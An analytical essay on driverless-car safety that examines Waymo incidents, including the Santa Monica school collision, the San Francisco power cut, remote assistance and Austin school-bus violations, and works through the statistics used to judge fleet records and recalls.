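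Putting a hazard on the list doesn't guarantee that the cars will handle it. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about cars driving into construction zones. The problem came back after the motorway service began in November 2025 and brought the cars into faster, more complicated zones.

General caution avoids the need to name every hazard. The car slows or stops for anything it can't identify, and goes on only when there is good reason to think it may. This would have kept the cars off the hoses and out of the flood, provided they detected something there. But they will also stop for harmless things. If a detector raises one false alarm every 100 miles, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day will stop needlessly 4,500 times a day. If each stop takes a remote assistant two minutes, the company's assistants will spend 150 hours a day on false alarms.

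Such stops have held up traffic in San Francisco. Cruise told Guzman that its cars sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for long periods because it had designed them to err on the side of caution when unsure of the safest path. On 16 May 2023, when a crash had closed two of three lanes on Oak Street, three Cruise cars each stopped before passing the fire engine and again just in front of it, bringing slow traffic to a standstill. The car that stopped on a hose in January 2023 might have done less harm if it had stopped almost anywhere else.

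A car can avoid many needless stops by using its surroundings to decide how cautious to be. Suppose driving over a charged hose is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should then stop whenever the chance that a strip on the road is a hose exceeds one in 1,000. On an ordinary street, perhaps one unidentified strip in 100,000 is a hose, so the car should drive on. Beside a fire engine with its lights flashing, perhaps one in three is, so the car should stop well short of the strip, even if the camera picture is exactly the same. These numbers are invented, but large changes to them would not change the conclusion.

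I expect most careful people to drive this way near a fire, and it also explains the appeal of British Columbia's 150-metre rule. The flashing lights are much easier to detect than the hose, and they give the car a reason to slow down, look for a way round and call a remote assistant before it reaches anything fragile. The method works less well where nothing nearby is conspicuous, such as at a chain across a quiet car park entrance, so a developer still needs the list.

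Slowing down is also much riskier on a motorway. If a driverless car drops to 10 mph in a live lane, a driver coming up behind at 65 mph closes a 100-metre gap in about four seconds. Until the cars can recognise a closed lane early enough to avoid it smoothly, keeping them off motorways is safer. It is also expensive for the company, because robotaxis need motorways to serve airports well, as Koopman told The New York Times.

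## Driving with care when the law is obeyed or gives no answer

Careful drivers slow down on a city street outside a school when there are children about, even if the speed limit would let them go faster. Slowing down there adds only a few seconds to the journey and puts hardly anyone at risk. Careful drivers also know when to stop waiting and go, so that they don't hold up everyone queuing behind them. Driverless cars have failed to slow down when they should have, and have also waited too long, without clearly breaking any specific rule.

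### The child outside the Santa Monica school

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph, past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The car braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

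The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. This is possible but doesn't follow from the distances. If the girl appeared when the car was 8 metres away, the car was already 4 metres past the end of the zone, and it could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph in just over 3 metres. The NTSB has not published the car's speed at the boundary.

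NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering about 3,067 cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the speed limits and how it behaved after the impact. In asking about caution, NHTSA assumes that a lawful speed can still be too fast. In September 2026 the NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the crash and had not determined a probable cause.

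Waymo defended its car in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), saying that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a collision at 14 mph involves more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. Billy Riggs, the San Francisco professor, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more.

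These are good arguments about braking, but Waymo's comparison leaves out the choice of speed beforehand. It puts the human driver in "this same situation", which presumably means already doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. The result of the reasonable driver test that Koopman and Widen propose would also depend on when the human starts driving. An attentive person who took over when the girl appeared might have done worse than the car, while one who had driven from the stop sign might have been going more slowly.

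### What a slower approach would have changed

The table shows how far a car travels before it stops, assuming it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | 4.8 m | 8.6 m |
| 15 mph | 3.4 m | 3.7 m | 7.1 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 1.7 m | 3.9 m |

On these assumptions, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph travels about 8 metres between the girl's appearance and the collision. It would have stopped nearly a metre short of her from 15 mph, and about 4 metres short from 10 mph. A different response time or braking rate would change these distances, but the car would still stop in time from either lower speed as long as the same values applied at every speed.

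By the same calculation, Waymo's hypothetical human driver, who starts at 17 mph and hits the girl at 14, takes about 0.85 seconds to respond. Starting at 10 mph, the same driver would stop in 5.5 metres, with 2.5 metres to spare. An attentive person driving at 10 mph would therefore have done better than the car did at 17, despite reacting more slowly.

The calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance ahead of a slower car. But a slower car would have arrived later, which might also have helped by giving her time to finish crossing in front of it. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she was almost past it.

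Driving 200 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes 18 seconds longer. That seems a short delay to accept on a street where cars were letting children out, and the car had just stopped in front of the school. In Waymo's favour, 17 mph was already well below the limit. The software may have set that speed because of the children, or the car may have been speeding up after its turn. The second explanation would be more worrying. It should be possible to tell from the car's records which is right.

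A car can also show too little care at walking pace. In October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat. Video shows the cat was under the car for several seconds before the car pulled away, while a woman crouched alongside trying to lure the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. A driver could not have seen the cat from the seat either, but someone crouching beside the wheels is a good reason to wait and find out why they are there.

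### Cars that stop or wait too long

A car that stops whenever it is unsure can also stop in a harmful place. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. KQED, citing a federal incident report, says it stayed there until emergency crews lifted one side of the car. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 mph and tried to get out before it stopped. Even if the passenger caused the accident, a driver who heard the screams could have asked whether to move the car off the foot.

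Braking for no good reason can also cause a crash. Suppose a driverless car and the car 15 metres behind it are both doing 30 mph when the driverless car brakes for a paper bag. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the driverless car slows gently, at 3 m/s², the driver behind can stop with about 10 metres to spare. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind hits it at about 21 mph. That driver will usually be legally at fault for following too closely, so a maker that counts only the crashes its cars are to blame for would leave this one out.

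Goodall's finding on rear-end collisions fits this pattern. However, it dates from 2021 or earlier, so it does not cover the cars of 2025 and 2026, which developers have tried to make less hesitant.

### A more assertive robotaxi

Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", as Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at the company, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco's busy streets. The excerpt on the website Human Progress describes a frequent passenger whose Waymo once got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, but now thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

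Other people on the street have been less pleased. A pedestrian named Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front on a crossing. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists other examples from the newspaper's report, including illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change bizarre because the company's main argument for its cars is that they are safer than people.

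These complaints cover several kinds of driving. Going round a double-parked car sooner can be safe and useful, whereas Tesla disabled rolling through stop signs in its own cars in 2022. According to electrive, Waymo confirmed the newspaper's observations, but Ludwick's quoted remarks show only that Waymo wanted its cars to drive more assertively in general, not that it meant them to make illegal turns.

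Schreiber's case is harder to judge. The car waited until he was out of its way, and it may have broken no rule. But he might have turned back for something he had dropped, and he could not tell what the car would do next. If it had waited one more second, he would have been another 1.4 metres away at a normal walking pace. That delay is trivial at one crossing, but a car that adds a second at every crossing, junction and lane change starts to become the passive car that Ludwick wanted to fix.

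Suryana and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but delays traffic. They point out that a human driver makes this choice by intuition each time, while a developer has to make it for every car in the fleet. When Waymo shortens a pause by a second, thousands of cars behave differently, and the pedestrians they meet have no say in the change.

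### Asking a person for judgement

A car that can't decide for itself can ask a remote assistant. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not watch over particular cars and respond only when a car sends a request.

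A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The software meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may ask even when it could go on safely alone.
2. The company's system passes the question to an assistant qualified to answer it.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and replies. Some replies are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. For harder problems the assistant may suggest a path round an obstacle.
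4. The software checks the advice against what its sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of February 2026 says the whole exchange between a car and a remote assistant takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car controls its own driving throughout and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Waymo's assistants cannot steer a car through traffic. The company has built one tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but when the letter was written it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff have more control and can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

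In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A specialised American team deals with crashes, police and towing.

Remote assistants can supply judgement only when the car's software detects that it needs advice, and their help comes too late when a child runs into the road. In Santa Monica the street was clear until the girl appeared, so the software had no grounds to request advice before then unless it treated the school run as a reason for doubt.

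### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went out. The law requires drivers to treat a junction with failed lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do so. But Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

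The cars stopped because Waymo had added a step to the rule. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that a car at a dark signal might ask an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution kept from the early days of the service. The car would then wait for the answer, normally for a short time. This makes sense for a single dark signal, because the car may have misread the light or a police officer may be directing traffic.

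Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only seconds. If requests rise by less than half, to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. The stationary cars also slow the traffic around them.

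Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to fetch the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had to move by hand. The count includes some stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. But it leaves out shorter stops, and even a one-minute stop at a busy junction can hold up a lot of people.

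A human driver who has passed three junctions with dead traffic lights concludes that the power is out and is not surprised by a fourth. Waymo's cars sent a separate request about each junction, although one power cut explained nearly all of them. Waymo now lets staff mark a whole region as blacked out, which informs every car there and reduces the number of requests. An alarm also warns staff when requests about dead signals rise. This should help in the next power cut, but in an earthquake or a mobile network failure the cars would need help with different problems and might be unable to request it.

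In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considers how the jams bear on officials' classification of the cars. Under the industry's engineering scale, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that a car which pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. The challenge is fair, because the cars were designed to wait for an answer wherever they were. Aurora, by contrast, told Markey that an unanswered request must not affect safety, and that its lorry would make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway.

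Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, an assistant who answers A first can't get it moving, so a first-come, first-served queue causes delays when time is short. He wants companies to manage their cars as one system in an emergency and to plan for emergencies with local officials.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. That is hard to accept, since other companies could build the same weakness into their fleets. A regulator could require each company to show how many requests from its cars it can answer at once, and where the cars will go if nobody answers. California's rule that operators must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds doesn't cover requests from the cars.

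### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use remote assistants. His office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. This is the most important finding, because without that figure the public cannot tell how much of the judgement comes from the car. Waymo replied that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its system drives, since the car settles most questions before an answer arrives. That is a reason to publish both the number of questions asked and the number of answers used.

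Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on how often its assistants could answer requests from the cars. Seventy assistants working round the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and they worked without a break, they could give about 1.4 million answers while the fleet drove 4 million miles, or one every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, but it could be one every 10 miles or one every 1,000, and the cars would rely on human help far more in the first case than in the second.

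The report also criticises Waymo for using assistants abroad, the only one of the seven to do so, and for not requiring them to hold an American driving licence. Waymo says its Philippine staff have local licences and train on American road rules. The objection has some force, because an assistant who has never driven in the United States may misread a scene that an American would recognise at once. But the report's example does not support it well, because the assistant involved was in Michigan, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a stopped school bus's signals were not active, and the car passed the bus.

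The case is stronger evidence against the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject an answer it requested because it could not determine the answer itself.

Markey's office was also concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's averaged 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that has already stopped. In the power cut, the cars were waiting for a free assistant, some for more than 100 seconds.

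In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the industry, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that remote assistance is neither new nor a scandal. They can both be right, because a sensible backup still needs enough staff and published data on how often it is used.

### Can anyone specify this kind of care?

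Engineers can write some of this care into rules. A rule might limit the car to 10 mph when it passes stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time, and the car would need only a map, a clock and the school calendar to follow it. This rule would probably have prevented the Santa Monica collision, but it would not help outside a birthday party or a football match. A more general rule could assume that a child may be hiding behind any parked vehicle, but then a five-mile trip on 25 mph streets might take 30 minutes instead of 12, so somebody has to decide how likely a hidden child must be before the car slows down.

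Officials can also ask companies to keep their cars off the road at certain times. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo to stop running at the start and end of the school day because of its cars' failures at school buses. Such a pause would protect children without requiring any judgement from the car, but people who need the service at those hours would lose it.

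Another method is to train a program on human driving so that it learns to take care. With enough examples, it could pick up cues that no engineer would think to list, such as a car door opening or a ball rolling into the road. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo already uses learned models, some fast and some slower, to predict what other road users will do. But allowing for a child hidden behind an SUV is harder than predicting the movements of one in view.

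The training data are a problem too. If most drivers pass a school at 22 mph and a careful minority at 12, the program will learn to drive at about 22 unless a developer first picks out the careful drivers. The records will seldom show why the slower drivers were right. If a child runs out once in 100,000 trips past the school, there is a 61% chance that 50,000 recorded trips contain no such case and show only that the slower drivers arrived later.

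Courts and regulators can judge afterwards whether a driverless car took enough care, as they do for human drivers. NHTSA's question about "appropriate caution" is an example, and answering it doesn't require anyone to have written down the right speed in advance. But such judgements come late. At Waymo's reported rate of 4 million miles a week, its cars would have driven about 140 million miles between the January crash and the end of September, when the NTSB's inquiry was still open.

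Regulators can judge a driverless car's driving afterwards without waiting for a collision, because the car records its speed on every trip. A regulator could ask for the speeds of all the cars that passed a school at 8:30 on weekday mornings and compare them with those of careful drivers on the same streets. If the fleet is consistently faster, the company can set a lower speed for every car.

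## Judging the road record and correcting failures

Most public argument about driverless cars concerns crashes, though speed records would show how a fleet behaves in ordinary driving. An official can divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare the result with the rate at which people crash in comparable conditions. Crash rates are a poor measure of compliance with a rule such as stopping for a school bus, because cars can break it many times before anyone gets hurt. Counting violations per encounter works better for such rules. A single grave failure may also justify action if the fault behind it is probably in every car.

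### Crashes per mile

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). These counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. If Waymo's cars drove four times as far in the county in 2025 as in 2024, their crash rate would have fallen by about a fifth even though the count more than tripled. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to its article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

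Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that, by 19 November, Waymo's cars had been in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California that year, or 94%. This share doesn't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often than its competitors' cars, because it doesn't account for miles driven. If Waymo also drove 94% of the autonomous miles, its cars crashed at the same rate per mile as its competitors' did.

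The most quoted comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo itself, including the peer-reviewed finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports a newer company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes.

Serious crashes are rare, so even tens of millions of miles leave a wide margin of error. Suppose a driverless fleet had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, an 85% reduction. With only two crashes, the usual 95% interval for the fleet's true average over that distance runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. The true reduction could therefore be as large as 98% or as small as 44%, which would still be a substantial improvement.

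The choice of baseline can matter more than the margin of error. Suppose people have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on motorways, and drive a third of their miles in the city, so their overall average is two. A fleet that drives only in the city and has three crashes per million miles looks 50% worse than people, although it is 25% better on the same streets. The bias can also favour the fleet, for example if it stays off the road in snow while the human figures include winter crashes. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the current data reflect limited operating conditions.

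Crash reporting also differs between human drivers and driverless cars. Two drivers who scrape bumpers may exchange phone numbers and tell nobody else, whereas a driverless car records the scrape. If police hear about only half of people's minor crashes, a driverless fleet with the same rate of minor crashes will appear to have twice the rate. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag.

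A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers must also treat fault the same way for both. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, in which Waymo did not appear to be at fault. Human crash figures normally include drivers caught up in somebody else's crash, so the comparison must count these three. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 crashes Waymo had reported by early October 2026 happened while its car was stationary. Other drivers probably caused many of those, though a car can contribute to a crash by stopping in a bad place.

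### Harm that a crash rate leaves out

Crash statistics don't count a patient's death when a driverless car holds up the ambulance, or a near miss when one drives into a construction zone with workers in it. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* mentions a California driver who said two Waymo cars had blocked her in for nearly 50 minutes. It also cites a CNN analysis of federal records and social media footage, which found hundreds of driverless cars running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or ignoring emergency road closures. The analysis shows that these things happen but can't show how often, because people post videos of strange driving but rarely post videos of a car waiting at a red light.

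The California DMV has begun to collect better data by requiring companies to report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and cases where a car gets stuck, as well as crashes. Officials can calculate how often cars get stuck per mile and see whether that rate is improving. The rate won't separate the car's performance from that of its remote assistants, since the companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often the assistants step in.

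### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet meets *n* stopped school buses and handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. An official can then look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n**

After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the official can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. After 300, a rate of one in 100 is still plausible. Every failure raises the number of encounters the fleet needs to support the same limit with the same confidence.

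| Failures seen | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 3 | 7,750 |
| 20 | 29,100 |

The same calculation applies to fatal crashes. If human drivers are involved in one per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet with no fatal crashes needs to drive 300 million miles to show that it does better, and a fleet with three needs to drive 775 million. At Waymo's reported rate of 4 million miles a week, the first distance would take about a year and a half and the second nearly four years.

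The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble future ones. Three thousand encounters without a failure at the same 50 bus stops in dry weather reveal little about how the software will behave in fog, or in a city whose buses have different lights. If three cars drive into the same closed lane on one night, those failures are not independent either. They put the workers there at risk three times, but they are closer to one failure when estimating how often the software misreads a closure.

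Software updates also make the record harder to judge, because a new version may behave differently from the one that built it up. Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether Waymo's cars had always passed stopped buses or began to do so in autumn 2025. If they had always done it, Waymo either didn't know or hadn't fixed it. If the behaviour was new, millions of safe miles with earlier software did not predict it. A regulator could make companies restart the count of safe miles after any update that affects the relevant behaviour, but a company that updates its software every few weeks might then never complete the count.

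### The school buses in Atlanta and Austin

In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a school bus that had its stop arm out and its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on 17 October.

Much more evidence came from Austin, where school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, but that is weak evidence of good driving unless someone was recording.

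Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November. Three days later, the Austin district wrote that five incidents had happened that month after Waymo's software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district was probably also referring to an earlier update, since five violations in three days would have been far above the previous rate. It asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

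On 10 December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for the fault, with the November software as the remedy. NHTSA describes a defect that could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping for it. In such cases the car has responded to the bus but wrongly decided when to move again. Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post. At a sign on a post, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear, but at a bus the driver must wait until the signals are off. A program that confused the two would behave much as NHTSA describes. This is only a guess at the cause, which Koopman doesn't claim to know.

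By early January the district had counted about two dozen violations. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) report Waymo's view that the November software had "meaningfully improved" its cars' performance. They add that Waymo met the district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' various light patterns, so it was still studying the signals after installing the fix.

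### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), focus on the Austin case of 12 January, in which a remote assistant misjudged a bus's signals.

At about 7:55 am, a bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The Waymo car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on with the stop arms still extended. The vehicle behind it followed.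 None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anybody.

The car was right to stop, and the assistant gave the wrong answer just before the car moved off. Adding a second assistant would help less than it would if their errors were independent, because both would be looking at the same video, and glare that misled one would probably mislead the other. With independent errors, two assistants who are each wrong once in 200 times would both be wrong once in 40,000 times.

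A safer design would not let a remote worker's answer release a car that had stopped for a possible school bus. The car would wait until its own sensors showed that the stop arm had folded and the lights were off, or until the bus left. A needless wait would usually last about a minute, but a person would still have to intervene if the stop arm jammed.

The assistant's error can't explain all the violations, because the NTSB has described such an exchange in only one of them. It listed another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. When it published these findings in March, it had not determined a probable cause for any of the violations. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board later added a violation from 25 March to its inquiry.

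### Did the update work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software.

The update may still have helped, because the cars may have met more school buses after it than before. Suppose NHTSA's list covers 13 school weeks before the update and 15 after it, and that the cars met 50% more buses a week in the second period. About 63% of the violations would then fall in the second period if the update had no effect, and about 15% if it cut the failure rate by 90%. On these assumptions, a majority in the second period means the update cut the rate by less than about 42%. The improvement could be greater if the second period was longer, or if people reported a larger share of violations once the problem was in the news.

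Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This could be good evidence that the later software works, depending on how many encounters with stopped school buses were observed, because a citation requires a witness or a camera. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week over 20 school weeks, and all of them were observed, 40,000 encounters without a citation would put the failure rate below about one in 13,000. If cameras covered only one encounter in ten, the upper limit would be about one in 1,300.

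### Waymo's claim to do better than people

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that the company was confident its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he said that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. He also praised the Austin district for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. Koopman replied that, by a rough calculation, Waymo's record was "dramatically worse" than human drivers', perhaps ten times worse.

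Neither statement gives the rate at which human drivers in Austin pass the stopped buses they meet, which would settle the matter. Both also omit Waymo's share of the traffic. Twenty violations are 1% of 2,000 encounters but 0.1% of 20,000. The national figure of thousands a week doesn't help much, because it doesn't give Austin's share and may include buses that were moving or had their signals off.

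The figures allow a break-even calculation. At the old rate, human drivers would have committed about 5,000 violations in Austin in about half a school year. Waymo's cars committed about 24, or roughly 0.5% as many.

| Waymo's share of traffic past stopped buses | Its violation rate compared with people's |
|---|---|
| 1% | About half |
| 0.5% | About the same |
| 0.05% | About ten times as high |

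Koopman's estimate would therefore be right if Waymo's cars made up about one in 2,000 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Waymo's claim would be right only if they made up more than one in 200, which seems high for a robotaxi service in a large city. The district had also reduced human violations below the 10,000 that Peña quoted. If it had halved them, Waymo's share would have to be more than one in 100. On these figures, Koopman's conclusion is more plausible than Waymo's, though his factor of ten is uncertain.

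A researcher could measure the human baseline from video of the whole street by counting both the vehicles that stop for a school bus and those that pass it. Stop-arm cameras capture only the vehicles that pass. If 4,000 vehicles met stopped buses in the footage and eight drove past, the human violation rate would be 0.2%. Waymo's 24 violations would be a lower rate, 0.12%, if its cars had met 20,000 stopped buses, but six times the human rate, 1.2%, if they had met 2,000.

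Koopman also notes that only 2% of the people whom Austin's cameras catch illegally passing a stopped bus do it again. That rate is poor evidence that people learn from one ticket while Waymo's software needed dozens of violations, because most people have few chances to repeat the offence. Someone who meets ten stopped buses a year and passes 0.2% of them has a 2% chance of doing it again within a year, even if the ticket taught them nothing. The whole Waymo fleet meets thousands of buses a week, so a fault that survives an update will soon show up again.

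### Why an average does not protect each child

Even a good comparison with human drivers would not fully answer the Austin district's complaint. The law requires every vehicle to stop for a stopped school bus so that a child can cross without judging which drivers have noticed it. The law protects that child only if the vehicles that reach that bus obey it.

An average failure rate can hide a place where the software fails repeatedly. Suppose the fleet passes one stopped school bus in 1,000 overall, but one in ten at a stop where low sun makes the bus's lights hard to see. If one Waymo car meets the bus there every school morning, the children will see a car pass about 17 times in a 175-day year. Human drivers also find some stops harder than others, but they differ from one another, and a person who drives the same street every day learns where the bus stops.

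A commenter on Koopman's post raised a reasonable objection by asking whether it is worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare cases if they greatly reduce deaths and injuries overall. If Waymo had left Austin, some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses and may crash more often.

But the district asked only for a pause around schools at certain times, which would have kept most of the benefit. Koopman mentions two narrower measures that Waymo could have taken, putting safety drivers in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to route its cars around them. A company that can avoid a known danger this easily has a weak case for relying on its average record. That case is stronger when avoiding the danger would mean ending the service.

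A single violation can therefore justify a restriction before anyone has calculated how often violations occur. A letter from the district's lawyer described a Waymo car passing a bus "while the student was still in the road". The recording shows that the software could pass a bus in the most dangerous circumstances and that other cars running it might do the same, though it can't show how often the software fails. The three fatal crashes in which Waymo appeared blameless had far worse outcomes, but they are weaker evidence of a fault in its driving.

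### Recalls

When a carmaker recalls an ordinary car for a bad brake part, owners have to bring their cars to a garage, and some never do. Waymo runs its own fleet and can update every car's software itself. In the school bus case, it had finished the repair 23 days before it filed the recall, so the filing took no cars off the road. The recall still put the defect, the remedy and the number of cars affected on the public record, where other developers can learn from them.

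The weakness is that the company decides when the repair is good enough. Waymo installed its school bus remedy in November 2025, and NHTSA opened its query into the remedy almost a year later. Waymo could have tested the remedy much faster. It needed 6,000 encounters without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 2,000, and a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week would have had them in three weeks. With safety drivers in the cars, the test would have put few children at risk.

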